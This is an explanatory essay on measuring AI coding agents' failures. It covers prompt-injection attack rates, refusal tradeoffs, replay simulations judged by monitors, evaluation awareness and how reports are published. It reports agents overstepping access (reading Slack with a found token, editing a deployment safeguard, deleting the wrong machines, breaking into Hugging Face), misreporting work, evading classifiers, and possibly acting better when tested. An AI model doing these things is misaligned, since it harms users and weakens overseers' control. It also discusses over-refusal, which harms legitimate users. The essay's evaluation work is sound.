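An outsider who wants the shop's agent to leak password reset links can hide instructions in one bug report, or in fifteen with different wording, and only one has to work. An attack's success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

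Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose every attempt had the same independent chance q of success. Then:

> 1 − (1 − q)¹⁵ = 0.085, so q = 1 − 0.915^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%

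For Sol, the same calculation gives 2.1%. But as with pass@k, the formula fails when some scenarios are much easier than others. Here are three invented situations that would all produce Astra's 8.5%:

| How vulnerable the scenarios are | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally: 0.6% of attempts succeed in each | 0.6% | 8.5% | 45% |
| One in ten is vulnerable, and 12% of attempts on it succeed | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
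| 8.5% of them fall to every attempt, the rest to none | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The single-attempt rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the rate for a very persistent attacker is even less certain. In the first situation, repeated attempts help the attacker, so the maintainer should limit how many messages from strangers the agent reads. In the third, limiting messages would hardly help, and she should find out in which scenarios the agent is vulnerable. Developers should publish the rate at several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI does in a chart with results for 1, 10 and 15.

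Older results show how badly the formula can fail. The blog Superalign reports that Anthropic tested attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, and found that 17.8% succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly succeed. Working backwards from 78.6% gives a single-attempt rate of 0.8%, less than a twentieth of the measured rate. Production safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat likewise reports that persistent attackers got through more than half the time.

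In the same tests, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts when the agent could only code with terminal tools. The kind of access can evidently matter more than the choice of model, so a developer shouldn't average coding and graphical work into one rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that most of Claude Haiku 5.5's remaining vulnerability on a Gray Swan benchmark was still in graphical computer use.

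Newer models resist these attacks far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even for scenarios of the same kind. Ranking Opus 5's 2.0% above Astra's 8.5% would be fair only if the attacks, safeguards and averaging method were the same.

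The measured improvement also depends on where the attacks come from. On OpenAI's automated attacks, the success rate per query fell from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement was about threefold. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker from the same programme that supplies its internal tests, so Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how the model handles new attacks.

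Testers also have to separate reading an instruction from obeying it. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board full of improper instructions. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to communicate through it 84% of the time and carried out the specified unauthorised action 52% of the time. The rates were 26% and 11% for GPT-6 Sol, and 27% and 0% for Astra. Counting every attempt to communicate as a failure would make Astra look slightly worse than GPT-6 Sol, even though Astra never carried out the unauthorised action.

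An agent could also get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads, but then it couldn't fix a bug from a customer's report. A developer should therefore state how often the agent completed the user's task while the planted instructions were present.

### Refusing attackers without refusing the maintainer

Sometimes the person giving the agent its task is the attacker, and the agent should refuse. Testers measure this by sending malicious requests, such as requests to write malware, and counting refusals. They can also count how many legitimate requests the model wrongly refuses. The two rates are useful only together, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every request and on the second by refusing none.

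Malicious and harmless requests can look nearly identical. The maintainer of an online shop may ask her agent to check whether a stranger could guess the shop's password reset links, and a thief may ask the same about someone else's shop. Developers call such requests dual-use, and should report results on them separately from results on clearly malicious and clearly harmless requests.

Anthropic found that, of the models it evaluated in Claude Code and computer use, Claude Opus 5.5 helped most often with dual-use and harmless security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Either result would be accurate but incomplete if reported alone. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but wrongly refused more legitimate requests. Neither pair of results shows that the model had become better at telling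 malicious requests from legitimate ones, because a general change in caution would raise or lower refusals of both.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common malicious requests are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious, and compare two invented models:

| | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Attackers who get help | Legitimate users turned away |
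|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 85% | 3% | 15 | 297 |
| Permissive model | 65% | 0.5% | 35 | about 50 |

The cautious model stops 20 more attackers and turns away about 250 more legitimate users. If the worst of those 20 could cause great damage, the developer may reasonably prefer the cautious model. The maintainer may disagree if she is one of the 250, but she can at least see the tradeoff when both rates are reported.

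A model's refusal rates for malicious and harmless requests should come from the same kind of work. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and wrongly refused only 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05%. Help Net Security describes the harmless requests as questions on sensitive topics in a chat setting, so the wrongful refusal rates don't measure how often Haiku 5.5 refuses legitimate security work.

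The Astra card follows the better practice of reporting both correct and mistaken refusals in a test of biology requests. SecureBio, an outside organisation, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI similarly warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

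### Separate rows for the model and the product

Safeguards can change every rate in this section, sometimes for the worse. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, and a classifier screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic measured Opus 5.5's helpfulness on security tasks without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so a customer with an ordinary account may get much less help than the result suggests. The company is also temporarily using a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

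*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores for the model. One measures what a customer receives, so it includes answers from Opus 4.8, which the product falls back on. The other measures Fable 5 alone and counts every refusal as a failure.

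A developer could publish both setups like this, with invented numbers:

| Setup | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate security work refused | Injection succeeds within 15 attempts | Destructive action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65% | 1% | 9% | 2.0% |
| Model with production safeguards | 96% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |

The first row matters to companies that build their own harness around the model and to anyone who wants to know what happens if a safeguard fails. The second row matters to customers of the finished product. An average of the two rows would not accurately describe either case.

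The label "with safeguards" needs a definition too. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says its evaluations include safeguards unless otherwise specified, right after contrasting the final model with a "helpful-only" version that has none. A reader could take "safeguards" to mean safety training, production filters or both. A developer can avoid this confusion by naming each safeguard that was on.

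Developers also can't calculate the second row from the first. For example, a model might take a destructive action in 2% of tasks, and a filter might stop 75% of destructive actions in its own test. The product's rate would then be 0.5% only if the filter stopped the same share of this model's destructive actions, and the model may fail mostly in cases that the filter also misclassifies as harmless. An attacker can also look for an instruction that gets past both the model and the filter. The developer therefore has to test the whole system, and test it again whenever a safeguard changes.

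## Estimating how often failures happen in real use

Tests of a model's code, honesty and restraint don't show how many failures its users will see in an ordinary week, because many of those tests use tasks chosen to provoke failures.

A team can't reliably estimate the failure rate in real use by scaling down the rate on hard tests by a fixed factor, because the two rates can move in opposite directions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues show this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using ChatGPT conversations rather than coding tasks. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe answers to hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. A reader who took 4.1% as the rate in real use would have overestimated it by a factor of about 200 and wrongly concluded that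 the problem was growing.

Over three releases, the real rate of a type of unsafe answer rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven. In three of the other six, the prompts, all about extremism, caused no failures in either model, so they gave no direction rather than the wrong one. When the researchers instead replayed ordinary conversations with the new model, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases.

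Developers can also replay real coding tasks. Once the model is in use, they can monitor live traffic and study the code that ends up in repositories.

### Replaying 54,218 recorded tasks

In a deployment simulation, a developer runs a new model on recorded real tasks, with simulated tools. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

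Suppose the shop's maintainer had been one of those employees. An agent built her password reset page, and she then typed, "Now make the links expire after an hour." Everything the agent did in response to that message is its final turn, which the simulation replaces:

1. The researchers retrieve the recorded conversation and the state of her files. OpenAI used only tasks for which it could recover both, and in which the agent had used at least one tool.
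2. They delete the old final turn and have the new model respond to her last message in the production harness. The earlier conversation stays as it was, even if a different model wrote the agent's side of it.
3. Another language model simulates the tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm the researchers want to predict, so the simulator writes a plausible result for each command. It can also run code in a reconstructed copy of the files.
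4. A monitor, which is also a language model, judges the new turn largely from the model's written reasoning. It assigns a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4.
5. The researchers repeat the process with the second model on the same tasks and compare the flags.

The results depend on how realistic the simulated tools are. In an earlier experiment, Williams and colleagues showed a judging model a real turn and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A figure of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the turns apart. In the Astra simulation it was 42.6%, so the judge still did slightly better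 than chance.

Severities 1 and 2 cover lesser misbehaviour, such as claiming more success than the work supports. Severity 3 is OpenAI's standard for serious misbehaviour, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to. For example, when a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another case, Astra edited a deployment script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the project's main branch. Severity 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

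### What 34 flags amount to

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 | 34 | 73 |
| Share of the 54,218 tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 0.045% to 0.088% | 0.107% to 0.169% |
| Flags per million similar tasks | about 630 | about 1,350 |

(Calculated with an exact method, the lower end for Astra is 0.043%.) At a rate of 0.063%, a company running a million similar tasks a day with Astra should expect about 630 serious flags daily. A team running twenty a day should expect one about every 80 days. Both could fairly call the rate low, but the company would need staff to deal with the flags.

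Astra's rate is 0.47 times Sol's. If we treat the two sets of results as separate samples, the 95% interval for this ratio is 0.31 to 0.70. The models attempted the same tasks, so the interval could be narrower. It would be 0.36 to 0.60 if Sol was also flagged on every task where Astra was, but OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the simulation how many tasks had flags for both models. However, many of the tasks presumably involve the same code and employees, which would widen the interval.

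Neither model received a flag at severity 4. Even with a perfect monitor, zero flags in 54,218 tasks would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 18,000 by the rule of three, or about 55 failures a day at a million tasks a day.

Although some kinds of misbehaviour became less common, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. A maintainer with customer data might care more about this than about the total.

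### Flags and failures

These are rates of flags, and the monitor can make mistakes. Suppose it catches 80% of serious failures and correctly passes 99.95% of other turns. It would then wrongly flag 0.05% of the 54,218 turns, or about 27. Only about seven of Astra's 34 flags would be real, and the monitor would have missed about two more failures. The corrected rate would be about 0.016%, a quarter of the reported one.

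The same correction would lower Sol's rate only to about 0.106%, so Sol's rate would be nearly seven times Astra's instead of twice. False alarms can therefore hide an improvement as well as exaggerate a problem. People could settle this part of the question by reading all 107 flagged turns.

Missed failures are harder to deal with, especially if the monitor misses more of them for one model. Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol, and OpenAI found that monitors generally did worse on Astra even when they could also see its actions. Suppose, for illustration, that there were no false alarms and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's failures but only 40% of Astra's. The true counts would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear. A developer should therefore measure the monitor's sensitivity separately for each model before claiming that one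 is safer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

A developer can check a simulation after release by running the same monitor on real traffic. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the real results. Four of the 20 show how much the quality varied:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
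|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error of the 20. The forecast in the first row was a success, since anyone who expected the new model to behave like the old one would have missed a threefold rise.

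Overall, however, the simulation's forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and their average score was no better. They did best where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer in 8 of 11 comparisons. Developers most need forecasts in those cases, but they can't identify them in advance.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the Codex simulation were off by that much, Astra's 0.063% could be anything from 0.042% to 0.094%, before allowing for chance. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

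There is less evidence for coding agents. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, a simulation suggested that it would take severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored the model's use inside the company. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a pre-final version of Sol, so the simulation wasn't purely a forecast. The monitored traffic may also miss the same problems as the simulation. The agreement shows that a simulation can predict flags, which is easier than predicting failures.

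Outsiders can't replay a company's private tasks, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They caution that public data for coding agents would need its own validation.

### When the model recognises the test

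Replaying real tasks should make a test harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled conventional benchmarks and alignment tests at least 98.9% of the time.

The Codex simulation matched real traffic less closely. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, its count of 34 flags is too low.

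Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 runs and received 39 fewer flags than Sol. For this effect to explain the whole difference, that awareness would have had to prevent a serious failure in 39 of those runs, or 0.75%, which is twelve times Astra's overall rate of flags. That seems high, but it is possible because a situation that tempts an agent to misbehave may also look like a test.

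OpenAI addressed the concern by excluding every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. OpenAI points out that the original traffic came from several models, so the 0.76% isn't a clean baseline for Astra, and it puts more weight on the 42.6% result from the realism test.

The first reply is good evidence that stated awareness doesn't explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out awareness that Astra left out of its reasoning. The realism test doesn't rule that out either, because Sol was the judge and Astra may notice things that Sol misses.

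Apollo Research concluded little from the low rates in its tests of Astra, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing. Such awareness is much less common in OpenAI's simulation, but 9.6% is still too high to ignore. Developers should publish the failure rate both with and without the runs that show awareness, as OpenAI did for the comparison between models.

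### Monitoring live traffic

Monitoring real use removes the need to simulate tools or guess what users will ask. It also finds failures that few testers would think to stage. In one internal session, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the work running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

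A failure measured in real use may already have caused harm. A change in the failure rate can also be hard to interpret, because users change what they ask for and developers change the harness. Williams and colleagues found that, in their ChatGPT data, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. A developer who compares the month before a release with the month after may therefore attribute an ordinary fluctuation to the new model.

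Published monitoring rates also use different denominators. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company and caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That rate isn't directly comparable with Astra's 0.063%, because one turn of a coding agent can contain many completions. If each task takes fifty completions, 0.01% of completions could be up to 0.5% of tasks. The two companies also counted different behaviours, so we can't tell from these figures which model is safer.

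A developer can estimate what its monitor misses by having people read some of the sessions it passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor sorts a million sessions into three groups:

| Group | Sessions | People read | Real failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Borderline | 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| Passed | 989,400 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to about 3,000 |

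The best estimate is 600 failures, or 0.06%. Reading extra borderline sessions is efficient because failures are more common there. But the largest uncertainty comes from sessions that look clean, and reading 1,000 more of them would only halve it. Testers can also insert sessions with known failures to see how many the monitor catches, although this only covers failures they know how to stage.

With Astra, OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model has tools. OpenAI could therefore compare its internal forecast with what happens to customers, whose work may be quite different from its own engineers' work.

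### Code already in repositories

A session can look harmless and still leave a flaw that nobody notices for months. To find such failures, researchers can study AI-written code that projects have already merged. They first have to work out which code that is, and each method has its own bias:

| Evidence that AI wrote the code | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A commit names the agent as co-author, or comes from the agent's account | Misses code that people pasted in or committed under their own names |
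| The project contains a settings file for a coding agent | Shows that somebody used an agent, but not for which changes |
| A classifier judges the style of the code | Mislabels some human code, and may fail on newer models |
| The tool's own logs record which lines it wrote | Usually only the vendor or employer has them, and people may have edited the lines since |

Mislabelling usually makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. Suppose AI wrote 20% of a project's changes, and 6% of those are flawed, compared with 3% of the human ones. A classifier correctly labels 80% of the AI changes but also labels 10% of the human ones as AI. A third of the changes in its "AI" group are then human. The measured flaw rates would be 5.0% for the "AI" group and 3.2% for the "human" group, so AI code would appear about 1.6 times as likely to be flawed, when the true ratio is 2.

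Researchers also have to choose what to count. A scanner or a reviewer can look for flaws in the merged code. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are easy to count automatically, but teams also revert sound code when plans change, and they leave many flaws in place. Production incidents matter most, but they are rare, and tracing one to a particular change can take a long investigation. Older code has had more time to fail, so every change needs the same follow-up period, such as 90 days.

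Even with perfect labels, a higher revert rate for AI code wouldn't prove that the model is worse than a programmer, because people may give agents the tedious jobs or the ones nobody understands. A fair study would compare changes of similar size and purpose within the same project. It would still measure the model and its reviewers together, since the worst code never gets merged. The result is useful to a team that wants to know what will reach its customers, but the model's developer shouldn't present it as the model's own failure rate.

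### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

An average failure rate hardly shows an event like this. If those 700 runs were part of ten million otherwise ordinary tasks, they would raise a failure rate from 0.063% to 0.070%. The average would also count each run the same as an agent reading some Slack messages without permission.

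The Codex simulation wouldn't have predicted the attack either. It replays employees' coding tasks, while the incident arose from very difficult hacking problems. It also replays one turn of one agent at a time, so it can't show what hundreds of agents do once they find one another.

The incident was still useful because it revealed a kind of failure that developers could then try to measure. OpenAI examined the models' reasoning on similar problems. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, 43% included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of runs.

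## Writing the public report

After measuring these failures, a developer has to publish the results in a form that outsiders can check. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several formats, but none was designed for code models, so a developer has to combine parts of more than one.

### Five proposed standards

The strictest is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of tasks and runs, a measure of uncertainty, an example task with a response, and a comparison with human experts or a reason for omitting one. They also ask what result would have overturned the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer decided this in advance. They expect the checklist to be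 fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

Small details of a test can change what a reader concludes from it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives the example of a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, which asks for all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

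Two of the other proposals have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method beside each score. Its sample card for a small open model, OLMo 2, is easy to read but has no column for the number of tasks or the confidence interval. Evaluation Cards, released by Reuel and colleagues in June 2026, is a website that collects published results and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation and scores that differ between sources. It also shows whether the developer or an outsider ran each test.

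*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a report explain who the testers were, who chose and paid them, what access they had, and who reviewed their work. Readers need this because a tester with only two days and no access to the model's logs may find no problems even if they exist.

NIST's AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released it as voluntary guidance in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July still linked to the draft.

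| Standard | Applies to | Most useful requirement | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Benchmarks for chemical and biological risk | The result that would overturn the conclusion | Three of its developers compared three company reports with it |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published benchmark results | No compulsory fields, but visible gaps | A live site covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks |
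| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | A summary of one model | A procedure for challenging a claim | Sample cards for three models |
| Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues | A test and its testers | Access, payment and independence | Its developers scored 20 existing reports |
| AI 800-2, by NIST | Automated benchmarks | Results for each task, and carefully qualified claims | A draft that the international guidance builds on |

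Most of this use comes from the researchers who proposed the standards, so it shows that the formats are workable but not that developers will adopt them.

The standards also fit some measurements of a code model much better than others. The international guidance leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover most tests of honesty, agent actions and prompt injection. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little weight to reliability. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want reports to include the variation between runs and the severity of failures.

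A sensible public report on a code model would answer STREAM's questions about every failure rate, include an audit card's details about the testers, and adopt the EvalCards procedure for challenges.

### A specimen report

Suppose a developer is releasing a code model called Larch 2. It tested the model in version 3.1 of its harness, with default permissions and all production safeguards on. The "August tasks" are a random sample of requests from customers who had agreed to this use, with at most one per customer. **The model and every number in this specimen are invented.** All rates are failure rates, so lower is better.

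| Measure | Population | Sample | Failure event | Grader and its errors | Rate (invented) | 95% interval (invented) | Previous model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | August tasks | 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | The change fails the tests | Engineers' tests; on review, 8% of passes were wrong and 6% of failures were right | 28.0% | 25.3% to 30.9% | 34.1% |
| Consistency | August tasks | 200 tasks, five attempts each | At least one attempt fails the tests | Same tests | 47.0% | 40.2% to 53.9% | 52.0% |
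| Security | August changes that passed the tests | 720 changes | An engineer exploits a flaw in the change | Two engineers, who found 36 of 40 planted flaws | 5.0% | 3.6% to 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Invented packages | Requests that need a new package | 2,000 tasks | The agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist | Copy of the registry from the same day; no errors in 100 checks | 0.70% | 0.42% to 1.17% | 0.45% |
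| Calibration | August changes the model rated at least 90% likely to work | 600 changes | The change fails the tests | Same tests as for correctness | 16.0% | 13.3% to 19.1% | 20.0% |
| Honesty | Summaries of August tasks | 1,000 summaries | The summary contradicts the log or omits an important problem | A judging model, then people | 5.1% | 3.9% to 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Agent actions | Customers' requests, replayed on copies of their projects | 10,000 tasks | The agent destroys data or uses access nobody granted | Logs and saved states, which revealed 45 of 50 staged failures; people confirmed every flag | 0.06% | 0.03% to 0.13% | 0.11% |
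| Prompt injection | Attacks written by outside testers | 200 scenarios, 15 attempts each | The agent obeys a planted instruction at least once | Unique markers; no errors in 100 checks | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% | 13.0% |

The rows describe different populations, so nobody should add or average them. The last row gives a rate under attack.

**The honesty row.** The judging model flagged 60 of the 1,000 summaries. People read all 60 and confirmed 42. They also read a random 300 of the 940 summaries that the judge had passed, and found 3 that were false or seriously incomplete. If 1% of all 940 were bad, the judge missed about 9, which brings the total to about 51 bad summaries, or 5.1%. Relying on the judge alone would have given 6.0%, and checking only the flagged summaries would have given 4.2%.

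The interval has to cover both parts of this estimate. The confirmed flags contribute 4.2 points, with a Wilson interval of 3.1 to 5.6. The missed cases contribute 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 2.7. To combine them, the developer takes the distance from each estimate to the end of its own interval and adds the distances as squares:

> upper end = 5.1 + √( (5.6 − 4.2)² + (2.7 − 0.9)² ) ≈ 7.4
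>
> lower end = 5.1 − √( (4.2 − 3.1)² + (0.9 − 0.3)² ) ≈ 3.9

In the invented-packages row, Larch 2 did worse than the previous model: it tried to install a nonexistent package in 14 of 2,000 tasks, compared with 9. Both models failed on 5 of these tasks, only Larch 2 failed on 9, and only the previous model failed on 4. The difference is 0.25 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.1 to 0.6, so it could easily be due to chance. The developer should print the result anyway, because if developers drop every decline that might be due to chance and keep every such improvement, their reports will show steady progress even when there is none.

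This row also fails a threshold. Before testing, the developer had promised to claim a rate below 1% only if the whole interval was below 1%. The observed rate is 0.70%, but the interval extends to 1.17%. The developer can therefore publish the rate but can't make the claim. With the same observed rate, the developer would have needed roughly 4,300 tasks to support the claim.

### What belongs beside the table

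The report should link to a file with one line per task, giving the result for each model and attempt, because readers can't redo these calculations from percentages alone. They could also use the file to compare the models task by task or check whether the failures cluster in a few kinds of work. According to the comment from Princeton University, the NIST draft suggests publishing results for individual tasks along with totals.

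The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers used transcripts of customer-service agents to check each step against a set of rules, and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown. For Larch 2, the developer could publish 50 random transcripts per row, with prompts, plus every transcript that contains a serious failure. The random ones matter because a developer choosing its own examples will probably pick flattering or dramatic ones.

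The report should state the number of excluded runs separately. Suppose the developer drew 1,024 August tasks and dropped 24 because the test machine crashed. If all 24 were failures, the failure rate in the correctness row would rise from 28.0% to 29.7%.

Thresholds are convincing only if readers can tell that the developer set them before the test. The developer can publish them beforehand or give a dated copy to an outside organisation. The same document should name the main measure in each row, so that nobody can later switch to one with better results.

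Reports also need corrections and an expiry date. A corrected report should show the old number, the new one and the reason for the change, because others may have quoted the old one. Dhar and colleagues add a form for challenging a claim, a named team that has to answer, and published deadlines. Staufer and colleagues want testers to state what would make their findings obsolete, such as further training or a change in the system's components. For Larch 2, the report might expire when the developer changes the model, the default permissions or a safeguard.

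### Reasons to withhold, and what to offer instead

Publishing some of this material would do harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, makes openness the default, with three exceptions: data with dangerous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test tasks that could end up in a model's training data. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the system's developer. A code model's developer also has to consider its customers' privacy and its own trade secrets.

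| Reason | What the developer may hold back | What it can publish or offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Test leakage | Most of the tasks and their tests | A few retired tasks, and a score from a secret test run by an outsider |
| Misuse | Working attacks and exploits | Success rates, types of attack, and the attacks themselves after a fix |
| User privacy | Customers' prompts, code and logs | Rewritten examples, consenting customers' tasks, and access for an auditor |
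| Trade secrets | Parts of the harness, internal prompts, training details | The settings that affect the result, with an auditor's statement about the rest |

Test leakage is a strong reason to keep tasks secret. The Canadian department points out that developers can use released tasks to generate similar training data, so testers need to withhold a large share of the tasks to protect the test. Secret tasks can still leak during testing if the model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives them. The testers then need an agreement that the developer won't keep them.

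Privacy is an equally good reason to withhold the August tasks in the specimen, since they contain customers' private code. Removing names may not be enough, because an unusual function can identify a company. The developer could pay engineers to write similar tasks from scratch, release them, and publish the model's failure rate on both sets. If the model fails on 28% of the real tasks and 27% of the new ones, outsiders can use the new set with some confidence.

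Trade secrecy is the weakest of the four reasons for hiding a result. A competitor learns very little about how to build Larch 2 from the fact that it failed on 36 of 720 changes. Secrecy may justify hiding an internal prompt, but a developer can nearly always publish the sample size, what counted as a failure, and how many failures there were. Most security results can be published too, although a developer might reasonably delay a breakdown that shows attackers exactly where an unfixed weakness lies.

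Delayed release works well for attacks and old tests. The developer can publish an attack after fixing the weakness, and a test after replacing it. The delay should have an end date, because otherwise it can become permanent. Some attacks also work on other companies' models, so those companies need a private warning before publication.

When a developer withholds a detail because it is dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body and printing that body's statement in the report. The statement could confirm, for example, that an auditor read all 200 injection scenarios and found no duplicates. Readers learn much more from this than from a sentence like "we omit details for safety."

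### Tests and audits by outsiders

Few results are currently checked by an outside party. In the collection by Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. These differences may come from different settings rather than errors, but a reader who has only one score can't see them.

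Some institutions already run secret tests. In NIST's programme for testing models on unseen data, one group of participants submits data and tasks, another submits models, and NIST returns the scores, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so nobody can yet use the programme to check a rate of insecure code, but the same arrangement would work well for that. NIST's AI centre has also built a held-out chemistry test of 600 questions with the company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

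Government testers can get more access to a model than the public can. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models and many with safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements concentrate on national security, so they are of little use to a customer who wants to know about password reset pages.

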